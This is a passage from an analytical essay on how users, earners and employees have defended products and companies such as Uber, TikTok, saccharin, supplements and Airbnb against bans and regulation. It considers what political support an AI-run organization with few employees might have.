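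The model behind the 4.7 figure also seems to have treated each year in which ride-hailing was legal as a new legalization. If so, 4.7 is a poor guide to how much a campaign hastened a state's first law. The evidence is the paper's reported log likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, of about −1,001. With only 49 first laws among 400 state-years, the log likelihood for this type of model could not fall below about −294 (49 times the natural logarithm of 400). A different model, of whether ride-hailing was legal in a given state and year, also showed a positive link, so the direction of the result is more secure than its size.

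Wen and colleagues also found no link between the number of people who signed each petition and either outcome. Their counts came from archived web pages and from news reports that often gave only a round figure such as "more than 10,000", so they may have been too rough to reveal a link. It would also make sense if legislators paid more attention to Uber starting a campaign than to how many people signed.

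### Why would riders' petitions go with stricter rules?

Riders and Uber both wanted ride-hailing to be legal, but they wanted different rules. In a 2016 survey that Wen and colleagues cite, 76% of users considered insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification essential to public safety. For Uber, such rules meant higher costs and fewer drivers. A petition that reminds legislators how many of their constituents use ride-hailing might therefore help Uber become legal but also lead to rules it opposes. Wen and colleagues tested four explanations of how a petition could have both effects.

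One explanation is that legislators who fear losing the next election pay more attention to voters. Campaigns were more strongly associated with both legalization and strict rules where the two parties held similar numbers of seats, while the effects of lobbying did not vary in this way. According to the paper's coefficients, a campaign made almost no difference to the number of rules in a legislature that one party controlled by 80% to 20%. In an evenly divided legislature, a campaign was associated with about two and a half times as many rules, although this estimate is imprecise. The balance of seats is also an imperfect measure of how much legislators fear losing, because a legislature can be evenly divided even when almost every member has a safe seat.

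Campaigns might also attract reporters, who then write about assaults and crashes as well as convenience. In states with more news about ride-hailing safety, campaigns were less strongly associated with legalization and more strongly associated with strict rules. This fits the explanation, but because the news reports came from the year before, they can show only that a campaign went differently where people were already worried about safety, not that the campaign caused the worry.

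Wen and colleagues reject the explanation that Uber accepted strict rules in exchange for legalization, because campaigns were also associated with stricter rules among those that states passed after legalizing. This is reasonable evidence, though a legislature could legalize a service on the understanding that rules would follow. Lobbying was also associated with stricter rules in these later years, which complicates its contrast with campaigns. This may be because companies hire more lobbyists when new rules threaten them, but the paper does not discuss the result.

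One explanation is that users departed from the company's message. Some riders may have told their legislators that they wanted to keep Uber but also wanted its drivers checked. In just over half of the campaigns, riders could edit the text before sending it, and these campaigns were associated with more than twice as many safety rules. Where riders could send only Uber's own words, the increase was about 22%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Both kinds of campaign were similarly associated with legalization.

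Nobody has confirmed this, because the researchers could not see the messages. They also did not test the difference between the two kinds of campaign. A rough calculation from their standard errors, treating the two estimates as independent, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The states where Uber allowed editing may also have differed from the others in other ways. If the explanation is right, a company must choose between identical messages, which officials can dismiss, as India's regulator did with Facebook's, and messages that users write themselves, which may ask for things the company does not want.

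Airbnb seems to have had a similar experience. Research that Wen and colleagues cite found that the users Airbnb mobilized were often effective in defending its ability to operate, but sometimes pushed for more protection for hosts and guests than the company wanted.

### Defending a service and defending its terms

The evidence suggests that users defend a service's existence more readily than its freedom from rules. It comes from about 40 state-years of campaigning in one industry in one country, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the reasoning does not depend on who runs the company. Customers of an AI-run organization might sign a petition against a ban and then ask the same legislator for a right to refunds, or for a human to hear their complaints.

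A smaller organization might not need its own campaign. Columbia Business School, where Yue teaches, says Lyft benefited greatly from Uber's efforts, since a law that legalizes ride-hailing applies to every company in the industry. Uber held around 70% of the market, so it had good reason to pay for campaigns that also helped its rival.

Uber's state campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its number of lobbyists kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that Uber may have learned that mobilizing users has drawbacks. It may also have run out of states to persuade. Ride-hailing was legal for a total of 220 state-years across 49 states, or about four and a half years per state, so the typical state had legalized it by 2015 or 2016. The study counts only petitions for legalization, which Uber no longer needed in states where ride-hailing was already legal.

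If users care most about keeping a service, a company has an incentive to present new rules as a threat to the service's survival. Uber did this in an email in Illinois, and the governor vetoed the bill the following month. He explained in the State of Illinois' *Governor Quinn Vetoes Uber Bill* that local governments were better placed to regulate ride-hailing. Uber had also projected 500 new headquarters jobs if he vetoed the bill, so the petition was at most one of several influences.

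Uber did much the same in Colorado in May 2025. The legislature had passed a bill that added background checks and let passengers sue in the most serious cases. A state representative who says a Lyft driver sexually assaulted her had led the push for the bill. Uber said it would leave Colorado if the bill became law. CPR News' *Uber and Lyft urge Gov. Polis to veto rideshare bill* (2025) describes a pop-up in Uber's app headed "Save Rides". The Colorado Sun reports that Uber used the app to message hundreds of thousands of riders.

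Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill. In his veto letter, he warned that it could jeopardize the companies' continued operation in the state, though he also wanted them to be "far more accountable" for safety. He had already objected to the bill on privacy grounds, so he might have vetoed it even if no riders had contacted him. Uber's threat to leave also gave riders a reason to oppose safety rules they might otherwise have welcomed.

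The victory lasted about a year, until the sponsors returned in 2026 with what TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* calls a "toned-down" bill. Polis signed it in June. Companies must now investigate riders' complaints about drivers within seven business days (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Companies with at least 20,000 rides a month must also pay for criminal record checks on their drivers every six months (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

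Meanwhile, the companies' lobbyists helped put forward an amendment to a federal transportation bill that would shield Uber and Lyft from liability for crashes, assaults and sexual harassment, according to KUNC's *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month* (2026). The amendment would also override state rules, including those Colorado had just passed.

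## Have users saved products that governments moved to ban?

In June 2020 India blocked TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and about 200 million people there lost access almost overnight. Four years later the United States passed a law that would ban the app unless its parent company sold it, yet Americans are still using it. TikTok had asked its American users to call Congress, but the calls did not stop the law and may have hurt the company's case. The app survived mainly because Donald Trump, who had tried to ban it in 2020, changed his mind.

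Users have fought for other products too. In 1977 they helped keep the sweetener saccharin on sale. A rival sweetener, cyclamate, had left the market eight years earlier with much less protest. Supplement users helped manufacturers win looser rules in 1994, and vapers helped narrow a federal ban on flavored e-cigarettes in 2020.

### TikTok's appeal to its users

Chinese law requires ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to assist the government's intelligence work. On March 5, 2024, Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced a bill giving ByteDance about six months to sell the app. If it did not sell, American app stores would have to drop TikTok.

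TikTok showed many of its American users a warning that began "Congress is planning a total ban of TikTok" and urged them to speak up before the government took away their right to free expression. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), led by the bill's two sponsors, quoted the warning in a letter of complaint to the company. According to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt*, users entered their ZIP codes, and the app then directed them to call their representative and ask for a no vote.

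So many TikTok users called Congress that one office turned off its phones, and an aide worried about missing constituents who needed urgent help. Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reports that some offices received as many as 50 calls. That afternoon, March 7, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the TikTok bill 50 to 0. Six days later the full House passed it 352 to 65, with 74 votes more than the two-thirds it needed. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of March 13, 2024* (2024) lists 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favor.

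The sponsors treated the calls as evidence for their bill. They had warned that China could use TikTok to influence Americans, and now the app had sent thousands of Americans to lobby Congress with a message the sponsors considered false, since TikTok could stay if ByteDance sold it. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024) also accused TikTok of targeting users by location. That accusation seems to have been wrong, because Axios corrected its story to explain that users had entered their ZIP codes themselves.

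An AI-run organization that sent a similar message could expect a similar response. A legislator who already fears that AI will manipulate people would probably see a flood of AI-prompted calls as an example of that manipulation.

It is harder to show that the calls lost TikTok votes. Politico reported, according to Semafor, that they enraged undecided members, but a bill's supporters have good reason to claim that lobbying against it backfired. The White House and the Speaker of the House also supported the bill, so the committee would probably have approved it anyway.

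The calls also gave members little information about how their voters felt. If TikTok's 170 million American users were spread evenly across the 435 congressional districts, each district would have about 390,000, and 50 calls would amount to one call for every 7,800 users. Busy lines surely kept the count down, but many of the callers were teenagers who couldn't vote. The 170 million figure is TikTok's own and may be too high. The Pew Research Center found that a third of American adults used the app in 2023, which would be fewer than 90 million people.

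Most members of both parties had voted for the bill, so even angry voters had little way to punish its supporters. A user who turned against her representative would usually have found that the other party supported it too.

### A law that nobody enforced

The law President Biden signed on April 24, 2024, gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, which put the deadline on January 19, 2025. Had the law kept the House bill's 165 days, the deadline would have been October 6, a month before the presidential election. Supporters of the longer period said a sale would take time, but the extension also meant that no candidate would face voters who had just lost the app.

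TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued to block the ban, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The justices accepted that an effective ban would burden the expression of 170 million people, but held that the government could act to keep those people's data from a foreign adversary. The large number of users helped the government's case, because the Court cited TikTok's scale as one reason Congress could single it out.

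*Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025) reports that Biden, with one day left in office, said he would not enforce the divestment deadline. TikTok went offline anyway. Good Authority reports that the outage lasted 12 hours and that Trump took credit for the app's return. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) says the platform was back before many users had missed it. The outage was therefore a poor test of how users would have responded to a lasting ban.

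On January 20, his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), lists "saving a platform used by 170 million Americans" among its aims. Rozenshtein (2025) writes in *Trump Orders 75-Day Pause on TikTok Law Enforcement* that the order "purports" to halt the law's prohibitions. The prohibitions were still law, and Apple, Google and TikTok's hosting companies risked large penalties if they relied on the order. Trump therefore told the attorney general to send them letters stating that they had not broken the law.

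Congress had allowed the president a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was making progress. Trump issued further delays in April, June and September 2025. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, the last of these, gave the parties another 120 days to complete a deal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and Trump's orders warned states and private parties not to try. That left little room for the private lawsuits that can threaten other popular companies.

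The deal closed on January 22, 2026, just over a year after the original deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* reports that the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together took 45% of a new American joint venture. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors took nearly a third. ByteDance kept just under 20% and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. The deal valued the American business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year.

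Users therefore kept their app, while ByteDance gave up majority ownership for what looks like a very low price. It is less clear whether the government got the security it wanted. *TikTok deal for U.S. venture delivers on Trump promise* (Sherman, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity specialist who objects that the code still comes from China. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complained that the administration had negotiated in near-total secrecy. By July 2026, government lawyers had decided that the administration could use the app again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

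### Why did Trump change sides?

Trump announced his opposition to a ban on March 7, 2024, the day of the flood of calls to Congress. Sherman, Asiedu and Putterman (2025) report in *Tracking Donald Trump's complete position change on banning TikTok in the US* that he justified his position by saying a ban would double the business of TikTok's rival Facebook, and later that it would endanger freedom of speech. Nothing in their account suggests that the calls influenced him.

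Some of Trump's own supporters suspected that a donor had influenced his reversal on banning TikTok. *Trump's TikTok ban reversal comes after meeting megadonor* (Kim and Ibssa, 2024) reported that earlier that month, at a donor retreat in Palm Beach, he had met Jeff Yass, whose trading firm Susquehanna reportedly owned about 15% of ByteDance. Trump said he hadn't known about the stake and that he and Yass did not discuss TikTok. Yass and his wife gave more than $96 million to Republican causes in the 2024 election, according to Fortune (2024).

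However, Yass first gave to a Trump group after the reversal. Shaw (2025), in *TikTok Billionaire Donates Millions to Trump as He Repeatedly Delays Ban*, found that Yass gave Trump's political committee $1 million three days before the inauguration and $15 million in March 2025, about four weeks before the second delay. Those gifts can't have caused the reversal a year earlier, though Trump may have hoped for them. They could have encouraged him to keep delaying the ban.

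Trade talks can't explain why Trump changed sides, because he was not negotiating with China in March 2024. They do help explain why the delays lasted so long, since the White House needed an agreement with the Chinese government and only reached one in principle in September 2025.

Trump joined TikTok in June 2024, so his own following there also came too late to explain the first announcement, though it may well have strengthened his commitment. By January 2025 he had 14.8 million followers on TikTok and 8.5 million on Truth Social, the network he owns. Axios' *How Trump saved TikTok* (2026) describes a November 2024 meeting at which Trump said "I'm more popular than Taylor Swift" after TikTok's chief executive and the activist Charlie Kirk showed him charts of his views on the app.

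Jason Miller, an adviser to Trump's campaign, told Axios that Trump often talked about how much young people loved TikTok. Public support for a ban also fell, from 50% of adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to Pew surveys cited by Sherman and colleagues. In September 2024 Trump told anyone who wanted to save the app to vote for him, and after the election he presented its survival as a favor to its young users (Fortune, 2025).

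Much of the Axios account comes from people who worked to save TikTok and have reason to exaggerate their part. Tony Sayegh, who takes credit for suggesting the executive order, was Susquehanna's head of public affairs. Still, the users and the donor probably both helped save TikTok. Yass and his staff gave the company access to Trump, who stood to gain from its users' support. Once Trump broke with the other supporters of a ban, users who were angry about it had a candidate to vote for.

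Nobody has shown that TikTok users changed the result of the election. To influence Trump, it would have been enough that he believed they might, or that he enjoyed having them as an audience. This looks like platform power, but it worked on one politician after failing to deter 352 House members from voting for the bill.

### Saccharin, and the sweetener nobody saved

In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin from food and drinks, after a Canadian study linked it to bladder tumors in rats. The Delaney clause, a 1958 law, prohibited food additives that cause cancer in animals. The FDA had banned cyclamate in 1969, so saccharin was the only artificial sweetener left.

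Shoppers emptied the shelves of diet products. One man asked a Houston supermarket for 1,000 cases of Sweet'n Low, and in some congressional offices two of every three letters and calls were about the ban, Time reported. In BackStory's *Sickly Sweet?*, the historian Carolyn de la Peña says the letters came mostly from women, often on flowered stationery. Some wrote that they had never protested anything before. De la Peña says millions of people wrote. That figure is hard to check, but officials could not remember anything like it.

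The industry gave users plenty of help. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings 1984), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with companies and regulators, describes the campaign. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for the diet industry, hired a public relations firm and spent close to $1 million in less than a month. Its newspaper advertisements gave readers the addresses of officials to write to. Bottlers told members of Congress about the jobs their districts would lose, and warned broadcasters of lost advertising. Philip Morris, a tobacco company with its own interest in fights over consumer products, paid for Cummings's research.

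The FDA helped the council when it tried to avoid a panic by explaining that a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. The press found this ridiculous, and the council's advertisement raised the number to more than 1,250. The agency was also considering letting shops sell saccharin separately for people to add to food and drinks themselves, as Canada had done. Most American consumer groups would have accepted this, but Cummings writes that the council consistently portrayed the proposal as a total ban. TikTok later portrayed an order to sell in much the same way.

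Congress delayed the FDA's ban and kept renewing the delay, though it required warning labels. The industry had less success with its larger aim of weakening the food safety laws. Members introduced 62 bills in 1977 to amend or repeal the Delaney clause, and none passed. In a survey that year, 54% of respondents wanted the clause changed and 27% wanted to keep it. By 1982, more people wanted to keep it than to change it. As with ride-hailing, users fought to keep a product but cared much less about the industry's other goals.

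The same agency had already banned another sweetener, cyclamate, for the same reason. In a 1969 survey, 87% of people were grateful to the government for protecting them from cyclamate. Only 16% felt that way about the saccharin ban. Cummings thinks the main difference was that cyclamate's users could switch to saccharin, and consumption figures in the thesis support this. Americans' total use of the two sweeteners, measured by the sugar they replaced, fell by only 29% between 1968 and 1971, even though cyclamate had left the market.

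But other things had also changed by 1977. An executive at a soft drink company told Cummings that cyclamate had "taught industry a lesson", and the companies spent far more on the later fight. Americans had also lived through Vietnam and Watergate, which probably made them trust government less. The comparison can't separate these influences from the lack of a substitute.

The science had little to do with which sweetener survived. Cummings writes that by 1984 new research had largely cleared cyclamate but strengthened the case against saccharin. The FDA still kept its ban on cyclamate. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens because the rats' tumors had come from a process that does not seem to occur in people. The letter writers turned out to be right about the risk, although few could have known that when they wrote.

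### The vitamin ban that was never proposed

Supplement makers showed that a company can mobilize people against a ban that nobody has proposed. *Dietary Supplements* (Porter 1993), a report for Congress, traces the dispute to a 1990 law that required the FDA to write rules for food labels and health claims. Supplements counted as food, so their makers would need better evidence before advertising that a pill prevented disease.

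The Nutritional Health Alliance, a coalition of industry groups, told customers in a brochure to write to Congress or "kiss your supplements goodby", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. In a television advertisement, a SWAT team burst into the actor Mel Gibson's house and seized his vitamins. A director of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the warning of a ban "the big lie of 1993", according to Holmes (1994).

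Health food stores were well placed to spread the message because their customers came in regularly and often trusted them. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *DSHEA* describes "blackout days" in stores nationwide, and petitions and postcards for shoppers to send. Time reported thousands of letters, faxes and emails, and rallies in Los Angeles, Washington and New York. They brought together left-wing followers of alternative medicine and right-wing libertarians, who agreed on little except their distrust of the government and doctors. As early as March 1993, the FDA's deputy commissioner for policy credited "a vigorous grass roots lobbying campaign" with bringing the issue before Congress (Taylor 1993, *The Dietary Supplement Debate of 1993*).

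The resulting law, Congress' *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (1994), went well beyond preventing a ban by requiring the FDA to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it. Unlike Uber's riders and saccharin's defenders, supplement users also helped the industry escape rules, apparently because many believed they would otherwise lose their vitamins.

That protection eventually failed for ephedra, a stimulant that people took to lose weight. It stayed on the market for years while reports of heart attacks and strokes accumulated. In 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking it, died of heatstroke during spring training. The FDA banned ephedra the following year. By then the agency had plenty of evidence, people had read about Bechler's death, and dieters could switch to other products.

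### Flavored e-cigarettes

In September 2019 the Trump administration announced it would clear flavored e-cigarettes from the market. More than a quarter of high school students were vaping, and an outbreak of lung injuries was killing people. Investigators later traced most of the injuries to an additive in cannabis products, but by then many Americans associated the injuries with vaping in general.

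Vape shops, trade groups and adult vapers organized against the plan under the slogan "We vape, we vote", and some rallied near the White House in November. Many said flavors had helped them quit smoking, a more personal claim than most riders could make about Uber. They also had the attention of the president, who was about to run for re-election and whose advisers reportedly worried about vapers' votes in swing states.

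The FDA announced a much narrower policy in January 2020. It acted against flavored cartridges, the type most popular with teenagers, but exempted menthol, the bottled liquids that vape shops sold, and disposable e-cigarettes. Many teenagers soon switched to disposables. Vapers seem to have won a concession that mostly benefited the shops they used.

Vapers had less success later. The FDA rejected applications to sell more than a million flavored e-cigarette products, and the Supreme Court largely sided with the agency in April 2025. Users still got some of what regulators and the courts had refused them, because weak enforcement left illegal disposables easy to buy.

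In California, tobacco companies forced a referendum on a state ban on flavored tobacco, including most flavored e-cigarettes. This delayed the ban for about two years, but 63% of voters upheld it in November 2022. People who don't vape greatly outnumber those who do, so a determined minority of users has much less influence in a statewide vote on their product alone than it can have over a president who expects a close election in a few states.

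### The Indian ban on TikTok

India blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on June 29, 2020, two weeks after twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops. The government used an existing power to block online services on security grounds, so it didn't need a vote in parliament. TikTok was gone from India's app stores within a day. The company denied sharing Indian users' data with China and said it would comply.

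India had more TikTok users than the United States, and some of them earned a living from the app. Users had no time to organize before the ban took effect, and afterwards anyone who campaigned for the app's return would have been defending a Chinese company while the country was mourning its soldiers. Indian rivals gained millions of users within days, and Instagram introduced its own short-video feature in India in July. By the time the government made the ban permanent in January 2021, many of TikTok's stars had rebuilt their audiences elsewhere.

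### What the rescued products had in common

The cases differ in how easily users could find a substitute, how badly they needed the product, whether it had visibly harmed anyone, how much officials distrusted the company behind it, and whether one official could stop enforcement.

| Case | Substitutes | Need | Visible victims | Distrust of the company | Could one official stop enforcement? | Outcome |
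|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclamate, 1969 | Saccharin | Dieting, diabetes | None | Low | Doubtful | Lasting ban |
| Saccharin, 1977 | None approved | Dieting, diabetes | None | Low | Doubtful | Congress blocked the ban |
| Supplements, 1993–94 | Few, for committed users | Very strong for some | Few | Moderate | Partly | Looser rules |
| Flavored e-cigarettes, 2019–20 | Tobacco and menthol flavors | Strong for former smokers | Teenagers, lung patients | High | Yes | Narrower ban |
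| TikTok in India, 2020 | Many | Income for some | None | Very high | Yes, but none wanted to | Lasting ban |
| TikTok in the US, 2024–26 | Many | Income for some | None | High | Yes | New owners, same app |

Substitutes seem to explain the difference between the two sweeteners, but they can't explain why TikTok survived in one country and not the other. Americans could have moved to Instagram or YouTube just as Indians did. But the American law gave ByteDance 270 days, which left time for a presidential campaign, a lawsuit and a change of government. India acted before users, donors or rival politicians could do anything.

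The two countries also show why it matters who can suspend a ban. An American president wanted to save TikTok and could do so by instructing one subordinate. The Delaney clause appeared to require a ban on saccharin, though Cummings points out that the FDA had ignored the clause more often than it had followed it. Opponents of the ban therefore went to Congress, where they needed a majority and got one only because so many members were hearing from their constituents. A company whose fate depends on one official may gain more from a donor and a chart that flatters that official than from a million letters from users.

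A ban is easier to defend when the product has visible victims, but the product's users can also attract sympathy. The FDA estimated that saccharin might cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year, according to *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977). Nobody could identify any of those patients. Opponents of the ban included diabetics, whose associations testified in Congress, and the family company that made Sweet'n Low, which employed 500 people in a poor part of New York City.

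Distrust of a company seems to do the most damage when the company itself asks for help. TikTok's large user base still helped it after its phone campaign failed, because Trump could court those users without appearing to take orders from ByteDance. The saccharin producers had been more careful. According to Cummings, the Calorie Control Council shielded the soft drink companies from criticism by placing the advertisements in its own name.

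Six cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially when several conditions changed at once. Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments try to ban 100 products and users save 20 of them. If writers record half of the rescues but only a tenth of the successful bans, the record will contain 10 rescues and 8 bans. A reader would conclude that users win more than half the time, when they win one time in five.

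The record can also understate users' influence, because it leaves out bans that officials never proposed for fear of a product's users. But most products probably have nobody to fight for them. Cummings calls saccharin exceptional among potentially hazardous additives, since manufacturers can replace many of the others and few shoppers would feel they needed a particular emulsifier.

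## What political support does an organization lose when it has few employees?

When the makers of Sweet'n Low opposed the saccharin ban, they could cite 500 jobs. An AI-run organization with the same sales might have only a handful of employees. It would still have customers, and perhaps drivers or sellers who make money through it, but officials do not treat those people quite as they treat employees.

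### What a workforce does for a company

Employees mostly vote near where they work. A company with one big factory therefore has thousands of committed voters in one district and hardly any elsewhere, and that district's representative will usually defend the factory without being asked.

Many companies prompt their employees anyway. The political scientist Hertel-Fernandez found in *Politics at Work* that by 2015 one in four American employees, or about 34 million people, had at some time heard from their managers about politics. Only 5% had in the most recent year or so, but the share rose to about 35% around the 2016 election. In Marketplace's *When companies tell employees who to vote for* (2024), Hertel-Fernandez still put it between a quarter and a third. Many of these messages just reminded people to vote. Others asked them to write to a legislator, and managers considered such campaigns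 about as effective as hiring lobbyists, according to Hertel-Fernandez in The American Prospect (2015).

In 2015 some Republicans in Congress wanted to close the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods. One manufacturer, which had employees and direct suppliers in 41 states, told its workers that people on the production line would lose their jobs if the bank closed. It then identified Republican members who might change their minds and asked employees in their states and districts to write to them. Congress renewed the bank, and the company's political manager credited the letters, though many other firms were lobbying for the bank too.

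Managers who run these campaigns have reason to believe they work, so the people who read the letters are better judges of their effect. In 2016 Hertel-Fernandez and two colleagues surveyed 101 senior congressional staffers, asking each to imagine receiving 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. They told some staffers that the letters came from employees of a large local company, and others that they came from ordinary constituents or members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

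Of the staffers who imagined letters from employees, 62% thought the letters represented opinion in the district or state, compared with 34% for constituents' letters and 29% for the citizens' group. About 65% said the employees' letters would affect their advice, compared with about 50% for constituents' letters. This second gap is weak evidence because only 29 staffers imagined employees' letters and 36 imagined constituents'. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

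The difference was much larger where unemployment was above average: 72% of staffers thought employees' letters were representative, but only 22% thought so of other letters. Each of these percentages is based on just 18 people, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Where unemployment was below average, the figures were 45% and 38%. Hertel-Fernandez concludes that staffers take employees' letters as a warning about layoffs.

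Staffers gave twenty letters from employees as much weight as 200, but they were imagining a large company, so the finding may not apply to an organization with a tiny staff. Twenty letters can make a staffer worry about 5,000 layoffs if the firm employs 5,000 people locally, but only about twenty if that is its whole workforce.

Some of this support comes from fear. Of the workers whose managers had contacted them, 20% had been warned that politics might lead to job losses, reduced hours or the closure of their workplace, and workers who worried about losing their jobs were more likely to do as their employer asked. In 2012 the owners of an Ohio coal mine told miners that they had to attend an event without pay, a rally for the Republican presidential candidate, Mitt Romney. An employer with this much power over workers can make them attend a rally, but they may not support the employer.

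### Who loses most in a ban?

Drivers, hosts and sellers are earners, people who make money through an organization without being its employees. They usually have less to lose than employees and more than customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city's ban on a ride-hailing company would have these effects:

| | People affected | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
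| Earners | 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Customers | 100,000 | $200 | $20 million |

An employee might be out of work for several months. A driver might join another app or find other part-time work, and a rider can take a taxi. The riders lose as much in total as the employees, but each rider loses only a hundredth as much as an employee and so has much less reason to act.

Suppose also that half of the employees, a fifth of the drivers and one rider in a hundred would change their vote over the ban. Those voters would be 500 employees, 2,000 drivers and 1,000 riders. If the company handed its management to AI and dismissed its employees, it would lose a seventh of these votes. If it also replaced its drivers with robotaxis, it would lose five-sevenths in total, and many of the former drivers would presumably vote for the ban. So an AI-run organization may lose much more political support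 by automating its service than by automating its head office.

Waymo is in roughly this position. When the D.C. council considered robotaxis, Uber and Lyft drivers had a livelihood to defend, but Waymo had no drivers of its own to send to a hearing.

### Airbnb's hosts and California's drivers

A retired teacher who says she pays her property tax by renting out her spare room makes a better political witness than a tourist who wants a cheaper place to stay. Airbnb understood this, and after hosts helped it win the 2015 ballot fight in San Francisco, it announced plans to support 100 local host clubs around the world.

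The hosts who make the best witnesses may not bring in the most money. In 2014 New York's attorney general examined Airbnb's records for New York City and found that the 6% of hosts who offered three or more homes took 37% of the revenue. A city can therefore divide hosts by restricting landlords with several properties and sparing people who rent out their own homes. New York City went further and restricted both groups. Under rules it began to enforce in 2023, a host must register, stay in the home during a short rental and take no more than two guests. Hosts who had only ever rented out their own homes protested, but most of the city's short-term listings disappeared. The hotel workers' union, whose members were also defending their livelihoods, had pushed hard for the rules.

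Hosts also quarrel with Airbnb. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the company infuriated hosts by overriding many of their cancellation policies and giving guests full refunds. Airbnb apologized for not consulting them and set aside $250 million to cover part of their losses.

California's Proposition 22 divided earners more openly. A 2019 state law would have made most ride-hailing and delivery drivers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies responded with a ballot measure to keep drivers as contractors while giving them a few benefits, such as guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips. The companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and won in November 2020 with 59% of the vote.

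Some drivers appeared in the companies' advertisements and said they needed flexible hours to look after children or finish a degree. Other drivers campaigned against the measure because they wanted overtime, sick pay and unemployment insurance. Both groups were talking about their livelihoods, so voters could not decide just by asking what drivers wanted. One side also had far more money, which makes it hard to tell how much the drivers' stories contributed to the result.

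Uber predicted that if it had to employ its drivers, it would have work for only about 51,000 drivers in California instead of 209,000. It also threatened to leave the state. In an interview with Good Authority at the time, Thelen described this kind of campaign as a way to enlist customers as allies against labor. Because of these warnings, even a driver who wanted to be an employee might have voted yes to avoid losing the work altogether.

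Some drivers sued Uber over messages in its app, including one that they could answer only with "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK". California forbids employers from directing their workers' political activities, but Uber maintained that it did not employ its drivers. A judge refused to order the company to stop. An AI-run organization could send similar messages to people who earn money through it, and those who depended on the work might worry about the consequences of ignoring them.

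The drivers' interests still differed from Uber's after the measure passed. In 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize, as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance Uber and Lyft had to carry. Like the riders whose petitions accompanied stricter safety rules, drivers wanted the app to survive but on better terms for them.

### What could an AI-run organization use instead?

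An organization with few employees could try to give other people a stake in its survival. Most of them would support it because of what they received, as many employees do. The strength of their support would depend on how easily they could replace the money and whether they would still care about the organization if it stopped paying.

Sellers on a marketplace probably come closest to employees as political supporters. A shop that has collected 4,000 good reviews cannot take them to a competitor, so its owner has a reason to defend the marketplace even in a bad year. But sellers will also fight the marketplace over fees. In 2022, thousands of sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, closed their shops for a week after it raised its commission from 5% to 6.5%.

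Contractors and suppliers can give a company supporters in places where it has no staff. Lockheed Martin advertises how many jobs in each state depend on its F-35 fighter jet. An AI-run organization could spread its purchases the same way, and its suppliers' employees could write to Congress on its behalf. This support should last as long as the contracts are large and hard to replace. A cleaning firm with a dozen other clients is unlikely to write to Congress about one of them.

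Sharing revenue more widely seems less reliable. Before selling shares to the public in 2019, Uber announced one-time payments of $100 to $10,000 each to more than a million drivers. Some drivers went on strike over pay the following month. Regular payments might do better, but people who receive a share tend to want a larger one. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. The dividend did not make Alaskans natural allies of the oil companies, because oil taxes also help pay for state services. As Hertel-Fernandez recounts, the companies won a tax cut in 2013 despite considerable public support for taxing them more. A business group that helps employers contact their workers generated more than 12,400 letters on the issue, over 200 per legislator.

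Investors have a larger stake, but they make unpersuasive witnesses. In 2015 a group called ResponsibleOhio spent more than $20 million on a ballot measure to legalize marijuana in Ohio. Barry and Pollman explain that the measure would have given the group's backers the exclusive right to grow the drug for recreational use. Voters rejected it. Investors also have less reason than employees to fight a ban, because they can sell their shares when one begins to look likely. Giving millions of customers a few dollars' worth of shares or digital tokens would make the owners more sympathetic, but few of them will go to a hearing to protect such a small investment.

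Local taxes give officials a reason to defend an organization for as long as the revenue lasts. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets more than a third of its general budget from data centers, so its leaders cannot realistically ban them. But the county's dependence on its existing data centers still left it free to restrict new ones. In 2025, after residents complained about noise and power lines, it ended the automatic right to build data centers in much of the county.

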